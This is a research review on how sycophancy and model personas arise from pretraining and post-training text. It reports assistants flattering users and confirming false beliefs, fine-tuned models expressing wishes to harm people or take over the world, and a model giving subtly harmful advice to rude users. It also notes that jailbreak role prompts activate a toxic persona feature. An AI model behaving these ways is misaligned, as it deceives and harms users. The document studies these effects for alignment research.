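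Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers. To see whether raters might have encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label how the replies in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data differed on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

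The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters were also less reliable on harder misconceptions.

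These figures overstate how often ordinary training would reward a falsehood, because the researchers picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 drafts. The brief corrections also gave no reasons, so the preference model may have been rewarding detail as well as agreement. On the other hand, the raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who do might be even happier to have them confirmed.

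Agreement is often the right answer, which makes preference data harder to interpret. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare models, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was for justified agreement.

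The exceptions matter for advice. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether people prefer flattery therefore depends on who is rating, what they are rating and how the researchers ask the question.

Even a small preference can have a larger effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of preference training, each reply's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of training, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with a user's false belief, then

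change in that share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average multiplier for replies that agree, m₀ is the average for replies that don't, and Z is the average for all replies. If the model agrees 20% of the time, and agreement gets a multiplier of 2 while correction gets 1, then Z is 1.2. The share of replies that agree rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.2, or about 13 points, to 33%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same multipliers would raise that share to about 2%.

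Earlier training thus limits what preference training can do in this model. Preference training can amplify a habit of agreeing, but it has little effect if the habit is very rare. Looking for a single origin is also somewhat artificial, since the final rate of sycophancy depends on both the starting habit and the reward.

### Is preference training the main cause?

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy. They tested three models on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by 4.2 points on average.

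They also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all for supervised fine-tuning. Those datasets often described named people and used words like "glad" and "pleased".

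This is good evidence that preference training alone isn't responsible for sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a source. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger assistants that had already had preference training. If raters had taught one of those assistants to flatter, a smaller model could learn the habit by copying its replies, and the stage-by-stage test would then wrongly point to supervised fine-tuning as the source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

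Their argument from volume is weaker. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in preference training a model learns from the difference between two replies, and in all three families the chosen replies scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones. A few comparisons that consistently favour agreement could matter more than many cheerful examples.

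One result fits neither explanation. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on Anthropic's opinion questions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning designed to reward checkable answers. Raters' preference for agreement shouldn't have much influence at that stage.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of an approval signal making a deployed assistant sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

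OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. Willison called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which explained how the company builds and tests its updates. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI said it had overtrained the model on short-term feedback, specifically from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This new reward weakened the influence of other rewards that had kept sycophancy in check.

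OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The company had asked testers to look at tone and style, but not sycophancy. Some testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it in comparison tests had liked it. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before future launches and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

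Going back to the earlier version fixed the problem, which shows that the update caused it. Whether the thumbs-up data was responsible is less clear, because the update included other changes and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with that reward removed. The company's explanation is still more convincing than a guess from outside. The comparison tests also support it, since they show that users can approve of a flattering model, at least for a while, and then complain once they notice the pattern.

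Forum text is an unlikely cause here. Nothing suggests that OpenAI retrained the model on a more flattering corpus, and the earlier version, which came from the same line of models, flattered people less.

### Warmth without votes

Developers can make a model more sycophantic without using ratings. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies they had rewritten to sound warmer. They reported that the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models' on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

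This experiment comes closer than the GPT-4o incident to isolating a cause, because the researchers knew what they had changed. It may also help explain why the polite BlenderBot agreed so readily with offensive comments. A model may learn from warm examples that kindness and agreement go together, even if no example rewards a false statement.

People seem to make the same connection. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots. When they found a chatbot more sycophantic, they also tended to find it more empathetic. They liked the excitement in the sycophantic replies but not the eagerness to please. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these a reader liked, so a developer who trains on it may get more of both.

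Written instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small Llama model on rules that promoted 20 such values and, for comparison, on rules that discouraged them. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules promoted a value and 36.9% when they discouraged it.

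That difference is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values that were likely to cause trouble. When they tested 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. But all 20 deliberately chosen values produced more agreement than their opposites, so a developer could introduce some sycophancy while trying to make a model supportive.

The assistant persona may matter as much as warmth. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more with users' opinions. But most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than they were by default. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time by default and 5% on average in character. The researchers detected agreement mainly by keywords, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that the default assistant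 is unusually agreeable compared with the other characters a model can play.

### How common is it now?

Rates of sycophancy vary too much between models for one figure to describe current assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. The worst model agreed inappropriately with 47.9% of them and the best with 0.18%. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

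Every model agreed inappropriately more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. The average increase was 7 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. Many assistants now remember facts about their users, which could make them more sycophantic without any further training. The profiles and messages were artificial, though, so the rates don't measure how often inappropriate agreement happens in ordinary use.

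### Forum votes as an approval signal

Forums can supply both source text and votes for later training. A developer can use the votes to decide which replies an assistant should prefer, even while ignoring how the forum's writers sound.

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2020) introduced DialogRPT, a set of models trained on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments to predict which comment in a pair had received more upvotes or more replies. Both comments answered the same post, so the models couldn't do well just by recognising popular topics. A chatbot could then write several replies and use DialogRPT to choose among them. The models predicted votes much better than chance, but the researchers didn't measure whether popular replies were more sycophantic.

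In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and from Wikipedia edits, before ordinary preference training on a smaller number of human judgements. The first stage helped the models learn more from those judgements, so it taught them something useful about what people prefer. However, the study didn't separate a preference for good answers from a preference for agreeable ones.

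The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Zhang, Wang and Jurafsky released in 2023, contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the researchers included a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not the older one. This removes that bias but can't remove others, such as a preference for jokes or for opinions already popular on the forum.

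In a preliminary check by Yang and colleagues, this dataset scored lower for sycophancy than both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data of all three model families. This is some evidence that the comments are less flattering than the text developers normally use to train assistants. But most of the 18 subreddits are for questions about subjects such as cooking, engineering or law, where answers tend to be dry. The average score also doesn't indicate whether the more popular comment in each pair was the more sycophantic.

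Forum votes may reward pleasing the crowd rather than the person being answered, because most of them come from onlookers. When a commenter on r/AmITheAsshole tells a poster that they behaved badly, hundreds of strangers can upvote the comment, and the poster's own vote hardly matters. In a private chat, only the user who has just been criticized can press thumbs-up, so those ratings may reward pleasing the user.

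A model trained on community votes could also learn to agree with whichever group it seemed to be talking to, because in a community where most people share a false belief, the votes would favour comments that repeat it. To compare the effects of onlookers' votes with those of ratings from the person asking, researchers could collect both on the same replies, train a preference model on each, and measure how often the resulting assistants agree with users who are wrong.

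## How do the voices in the training text become the assistant's character?

A base model can continue a post by a patient moderator, a troll or a grieving widow. Post-training turns it into an assistant that mostly writes like one polite professional. An unusual prompt can partly undo this change, so the model can probably still write in the other voices.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, argues that a base model learns to represent many characters during pretraining. To predict the next post in a forum argument, for example, the model has to represent the people arguing, including their goals, personalities and ways of writing. In this account, post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it.

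Marks and colleagues credit this idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who in 2022 described GPT models as simulators. In that view, the model is like the laws of physics, and its characters are like things that obey those laws. Physical laws can produce a kind person or a cruel one without being kind or cruel themselves.

The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each post-training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would have written the example's reply become more probable, and characters who would have written something else become less probable. As Bayes' rule, this is

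P(c | x, y) = P(c) × P(y | x, c) / Σₖ P(k) × P(y | x, k),

where c is a character, x is the user's message, y is the reply in the training example, and the sum runs over every character k.

Suppose a base model gives three characters the starting probabilities below. In the training example, a user describes a flawed plan and the reply politely points out the flaw.

| Character | At first | Chance of writing this reply | After one example | After two |
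|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous expert | 30% | 0.6 | 72% | 94% |
| Sarcastic know-all | 50% | 0.1 | 20% | 4% |
| Flatterer | 20% | 0.1 | 8% | 2% |

The sarcastic character was the most common at first, but two examples nearly rule it out. A reply that praised the flawed plan would instead have favored the flatterer. If the three characters would write such a reply with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.7, one example raises the flatterer's probability from 20% to 78%. These figures are invented, and a real network does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows how a small amount of post-training could outweigh a large amount of forum text.

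The persona selection model predicts that hostile forum posts in pretraining make a hostile character available without making it the assistant's default. That character stays improbable until later training or the live context provides evidence for it. An instruction to reply "just like a human" to an angry thread, like the one xAI gave Grok, could be such evidence.

If the model is right, traits that belonged together in the training text should also arrive together in the assistant. Marks and colleagues' main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when responding on unrelated subjects. Somebody who slips security holes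 into a stranger's code may well be malicious or sarcastic, so the training examples made such characters more probable. When researchers kept the same answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code, so that writing it was no longer a sign of malice, the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

In the comments on *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if models fine-tuned on such code had stayed harmless, someone could have counted that as support too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and offered a cleaner case. Models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states.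 The reader disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away. The reader also wanted predictions made before the experiments, which would be much better support than explanations made afterwards.

Sycophancy is a harder case for the theory. Another commenter suggested that some of GPT-4o's behaviour towards its users may have had no counterpart in the pretraining text, and that the model had learned during post-training how to keep people engaged. Marks and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that post-training can teach new abilities, that the Assistant need not be the same character in every context, and that they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory harder to refute.

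### Persona vectors

If an assistant draws on characters from pretraining, their traits should be detectable in the base model. Researchers look for them with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

To find the vector for impoliteness, researchers prompt a model to answer questions rudely and then politely. Another model judges the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. They then average the activations at one layer over the words of the rude answers (h̄⁺), do the same for the polite answers (h̄⁻), and subtract the second average from the first. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but if the averages had only three, such as (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the vector would be (4, 0, −2).

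Adding the vector while the model writes should make the model ruder, and subtracting the vector should make it more polite. Developers can also add a trait's vector during training to keep the model from acquiring that trait, which is called preventative steering.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to find out when such traits appear. They looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who might be evil or harmless, and had the model continue the description. For example, they asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

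To test a vector, they steered the model with

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖.

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of an activation in the model, and c sets the strength of the push. Dividing by ‖v‖ and multiplying by μ makes the push a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, so the researchers could compare versions whose activations differ greatly in size.

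Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is "shallow and ubiquitous online" and humour takes more skill, but they didn't count how often either occurs in the training text.

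The early vectors only roughly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). They could still steer the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so post-training had evidently not erased the directions the model formed early in pretraining. The researchers got broadly similar results with Apertus 8B, whose earliest available version came 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but its early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

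The stages of post-training affected the traits differently. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning weakened the steering effect of only the impoliteness vector, which makes sense if the example replies were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened later, during DPO. Reinforcement learning then changed little.

These results are easy to misread as saying that OLMo 3 became less sycophantic during DPO. The researchers measured

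effect of steering = trait score with steering − trait score without steering,

which is different from how often the model shows the trait on its own. Suppose a model scores 5 out of 100 for sycophancy normally and 45 when steered, an effect of 40. If training raises its normal score to 30 and the steered score stays at 45, the effect falls to 15 even though the model has become much more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues, who counted actual replies, found that OLMo 3 7B validated posters more often after preference training than before it. They were also measuring a different kind of sycophancy, emotional validation, which was rare in the text that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to build their vector.

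Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that pretraining supplies directions for rudeness and flattery, and that these still work in the assistant. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Their evidence doesn't establish that pretraining sets the persona, because post-training could combine those directions into a character that no single writer in the corpus had. They also left each model's training text unchanged, so the directions could have come from novels or film scripts as easily as from forums.

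### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per subject. They then tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice answered like a villain and suggested robbing a bank.

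To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning, then steered GPT-4o with each one to see which made it misbehave.

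The feature with the strongest effect fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as toxic speech in a story. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o talk like a comic villain, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. It also fires on prompts that try to bypass an assistant's safety training by assigning it a character.

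Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, remarks by fictional characters, and scathing reviews of films and other experiences. Many people write like that online. If training on bad advice strengthens these features, a model may be treating the advice as a joke or a provocation, as an experienced forum user might.

The source of these features is less clear than their effect. To interpret them, the researchers looked for text that activated them in WebText, the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, and in a collection of chats with AI models. They didn't train the autoencoder on WebText. The quotations show what the toxic persona feature represents, but tracing a misaligned persona to the documents it came from requires a different kind of study.

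In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. This fits the idea that training had made an existing character more likely, since a reward is only a number and doesn't describe how such a character talks.

The toxic persona was easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues made a GPT-4o model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, though that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. In a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above their original levels after 180 training steps.

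A few hundred good examples may therefore be enough to reverse a brief round of bad fine-tuning, but they wouldn't necessarily remove a habit built up over trillions of tokens. The researchers warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment. They also found that harmless human-written text isn't always a safe remedy, since GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on such datasets.

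Harmful fine-tuning may do more than select a darker character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o normally gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time. After training on insecure code, its characters became cruder, and it gave extreme answers 73% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code.

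Four models also became less consistent. Their scores for how closely repeated answers agreed fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but they also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. The models did not do detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only for that could miss the problem. The results suggest that narrow fine-tuning can cause persona instability by weakening whatever keeps any character steady, which has little to do with forum voices.

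### Which characters does the assistant copy?

The most direct evidence that an assistant can pick up habits from human characters comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026). The researchers used another AI model to help write 6,000 short stories with no AI characters, in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of them, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the other 5,900, everybody is polite and the advice is good.

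The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write these stories when asked for one. They then had another model play a user seeking advice on subjects the stories didn't cover, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the chats in which the user became rude partway through, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users, so the 100 stories caused most of the effect.

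The model seems to have learned something like "a helpful person who is insulted takes revenge" and applied it to itself. Copying phrases can't easily explain its behavior, because the insults and the harmful advice took different forms in each situation.

The experiment also unexpectedly showed signs of sycophancy in another model, Kimi K2.6, which sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the sabotage stories. When the researchers read some of these chats, they found that the model had withdrawn safe advice after an insult, apparently because it took the insult as disagreement. Sycophancy can therefore be mistaken for retaliation.

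To find out which characters' habits a model picks up most easily, the researchers gave two kinds of character in the training stories different quirks. When someone said "don't", a helpful adviser would start talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. After training on equal numbers of both kinds of story, Kimi K2.6 showed the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of test chats and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the bees and crows in half of the runs, so the difference wasn't due to one subject being easier to learn.

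The model retained the dismissive character, however. When the researchers told the assistant to be dismissive, it mostly showed that character's quirk instead. They found much the same pattern in a base model, so the effect doesn't depend on a company's post-training.

If the same thing happens with forum text, a courteous regular who answers beginners' questions may influence the assistant more than an openly hostile poster does. An assistant has little in common with a troll, so by default it should copy few of the troll's habits. It has much more in common with the regular, and may copy that person's faults along with their patience. Suppose the regular gives good advice for years but becomes spiteful whenever a newcomer is ungrateful. A filter that removed rude posts would keep nearly everything this person wrote, including any spiteful advice that was politely worded.

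Hostile posters could still affect how the assistant behaves if something moves it towards writing like them. An instruction to be edgy or unafraid of offending people might bring out habits the assistant learned from edgy posters, including ones the developer never intended. This would help explain how Grok's instructions could lead to antisemitic posts even though the instructions didn't mention Jews, but nobody has tested this explanation.

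All of this is extrapolation from artificial stories. The researchers trained on the stories in concentrated form at the end of training, whereas forum posts make up a modest share of an enormous corpus. Simple habits persisted when the stories were mixed with ordinary chats, but in a base model the preference for helpful characters' quirks was much weaker when the mixture resembled pretraining data. It is also rarely as clear in a forum thread as in a story who is helpful.

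Resemblance may depend on prestige as well as manners. In another test, the characters were meant to differ only in the university named on their clothes, cups or diplomas. GPT-4.1 showed the quirks of characters from universities such as Yale or Cambridge 49.6% of the time, and those of characters from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. The researchers don't know why. If the effect holds for real text, an assistant might copy a forum's self-assured experts more than equally polite posters who seem less distinguished.

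The researchers think that their results may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about two people contains no evidence about who the Assistant is, so it shouldn't change which character the model selects. The pretraining text also can't contain many helpful advisers who talk about bees when someone says "don't", so there was no such character to select. The researchers suggest instead that the model matches patterns in its internal state. If a chat puts the model in a state similar to one it was in during a story, it continues in a similar way.

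The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the Bayes formula, post-training changes P(c), the probability of each character, while the stories may have changed P(y | x, c), what a given character would say. If a model already treats the Assistant as a helpful adviser and then learns that helpful advisers talk about bees, it would talk about bees without selecting a new character. Marks and colleagues do say that post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it. But the theory then has to explain why a fact about fictional advisers spreads to an AI, and simple selection from a fixed set of characters can't explain that.

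### How far the assistant's style has moved

An assistant doesn't usually write like a forum user, whatever characters it draws on. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models roughly the first 500 words of texts written by people and asked for the next 500. They compared the models' continuations with the original ones, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that Douglas Biber developed for studying registers.

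*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises results in which models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. A forum user might write "the update broke the driver, so roll it back". An assistant is more likely to write "The update introduced a driver incompatibility, making a rollback the best solution", where "making" is the participle and "incompatibility" is the nominalisation. GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

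The differences were large enough for a program to identify a text's source 66% of the time. There were seven possible sources, six models and one group of human writers, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

The base versions of Llama wrote more like the human writers than the versions trained to follow instructions did. The version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), adds that the differences persisted in larger models. This suggests that post-training is the main source of the assistant's dense, noun-heavy style. In a separate comparison, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) similarly reports that base models generally matched the styles of human genres better than instruction-tuned models did.

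The shift in style is easy to confuse with a change in character. A model can stop writing like a forum user but still express a forum user's views, or give harmful advice in faultless prose, as GPT-4.1 did after reading the sabotage stories. The study is good evidence that post-training can replace the style of the source text. It is much weaker evidence about character, which Biber's features were not designed to measure.

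In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) also criticise how such studies prompt models. A model given a long passage by a person only has to continue in the same register. This tests what the model learned in pretraining more than whether it can tell which register a situation calls for, and it probably favours base models, which are built to continue text.

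Nieth and colleagues instead gave seven instruction-tuned models a description of the situation, such as a news report on a given subject or a conversation between particular people, and had them write the text from scratch. They compared the results with human writing in five registers: conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, news, and stories from an online writing forum. Every model differed from the human writers in every register. The closest model varied by register, and larger models weren't consistently closer.

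Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these don't reliably follow such descriptions, so their method can't confirm that post-training caused the difference. Their five registers also didn't include ordinary forum discussion. Pagan and colleagues' test with social-media replies comes closer, and some of the base models did best in that test too.

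## What happens when only the register of the training text is changed?

In an ideal experiment, researchers would write the same information as forum threads and as encyclopedia articles, train two identical models, one on each version, and give both the same post-training. If one assistant was then ruder than the other, the register would be the cause. The closest experiments fall short of this because some changed the topic or mood of the text along with its register, and the largest one didn't test how polite the models were.

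### One register per model

Myntti and colleagues, who measured how many tokens of web text each register contains, also trained a separate model on each register. The models had the same design, size (1.71 billion parameters) and training settings. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the researchers repeated text from registers that had less. They tested the models without post-training on nine benchmarks covering science questions, general knowledge, sentence completion and common sense.

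| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |
| Unfiltered mixture | 45.7% |

Forum discussion ranked fifth of the nine registers, close behind the top registers and well ahead of advertising and song lyrics. The researchers trained only one model per register, so the small gaps near the top may be due to chance.

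The best mixture combined instructions, descriptions and opinion, and scored 47.5%. Adding narrative lowered the score to 47.2%, and also adding forum discussion lowered it to 46.4%. The forum text may have done some harm, or it may only have replaced more useful text, since the total stayed at 100 billion tokens. A developer choosing data by these scores would have a mild reason to leave out forum threads, regardless of how they affect the model's conversational manner.

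The experiment held nearly everything constant except the text, but changing the register also changes the topics. How-to pages are often about physical objects, and the model trained on them was among the best at physical common sense and among the worst at general knowledge. Some of the differences in the table therefore probably come from topic rather than style.

The bigger gap is that the benchmarks don't test conversation. They don't test poetry either, which the researchers point out is unfair to the model trained on lyrics. The benchmark closest to conversation is a set of questions about social situations, but a model can correctly predict that an insult will hurt somebody and still write one. The results therefore don't show whether the forum model was ruder, more agreeable or less consistent about its identity than the others.

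Finding out would take fairly little computing. Training each model took about 10,750 GPU hours, while testing all 19 models at 50 points in their training took about 300 in total. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closer to an answer for one forum, 4chan, by varying its share of the pretraining text.

### Popular posts and ignored posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the character of four finished assistants after continuing their pretraining on posts from X. One group of models trained on "junk", meaning posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control group trained on posts of over 100 tokens that had received no response. Both sets contained about 1.22 million tokens, and every model then trained on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

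The result that drew the most attention was a score for psychopathy from a multiple-choice personality test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before the posts | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Popular posts raised Llama's score by 73.5 points, but the control group's long posts, which everybody had ignored, raised it by 37.5. Only the remaining 36 points can therefore be due to whatever distinguishes the popular posts from the control posts. The other 37.5 could come from something that all posts on X have in common, or from further training of any kind, which can weaken the effects of a model's post-training. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a third group trained on the same amount of, say, encyclopedia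 text.

Both sets came from the same platform, so this isn't a comparison of social media with another register. Besides the differences in length and popularity, the junk posts were on average angrier, more negative and more toxic, and their writers said "I" more often. Xing and colleagues treat these other differences as possible explanations of the personality scores but don't claim to have shown causation.

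Llama's score didn't rise steadily with the share of junk either. It was 39.3 with 20% junk, 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%. In a second version of the experiment, where GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality instead of popularity, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% and 46.1 with 100%. A single comparison between two models is not very reliable when the score varies this much.

The three Qwen models scored higher after training on junk posts than after training on control posts, but by less than 8 points, and Qwen 3 scored far lower after either kind than it had at the start. The much larger figure comes from only one model, so something about how Meta trained that model may matter as much as the posts.

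### What the psychopathy score measures

The personality test, TRAIT, contains about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on eight traits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which also uses the test, takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Xing and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that its questions describe a specific situation and ask for a decision. This is better than asking a model whether it agrees that it is talkative, since a model can easily make up an answer to that.

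Llama's tendency to choose callous options seems to have been real. Its score for conscientiousness stayed between 89 and 90 in all three conditions, so it was evidently still able to follow the questions. Losing that ability in the extra training could otherwise have explained its score on callous options, because a model that picks letters at random will score about 50 if half of the options reflect a trait, however well it would behave in conversation.

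Choosing a letter is very different from writing a reply, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have treated a user callously. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) show how far a model's answers about itself can differ from its behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples, then asked each copy whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one.

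The copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice correctly chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the well-behaved description, but they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of 350 questions, respectively, when the researchers sampled ten answers to each. TRAIT scores decisions rather than self-descriptions, so it may be more accurate, but Xing and colleagues didn't compare its scores with how their models behaved in ordinary conversation.

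They did test whether the models would follow harmful instructions, which requires written answers. On one set of such requests, Llama's risk score was 61.4 out of 100 before training on the posts, 68 after the control posts and 88.8 after the junk posts. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but complying with a harmful request doesn't show hostility. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their study of insecure code, report that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't show the broad misbehaviour that insecure code caused. A model can therefore lose its ability to refuse without becoming nastier.

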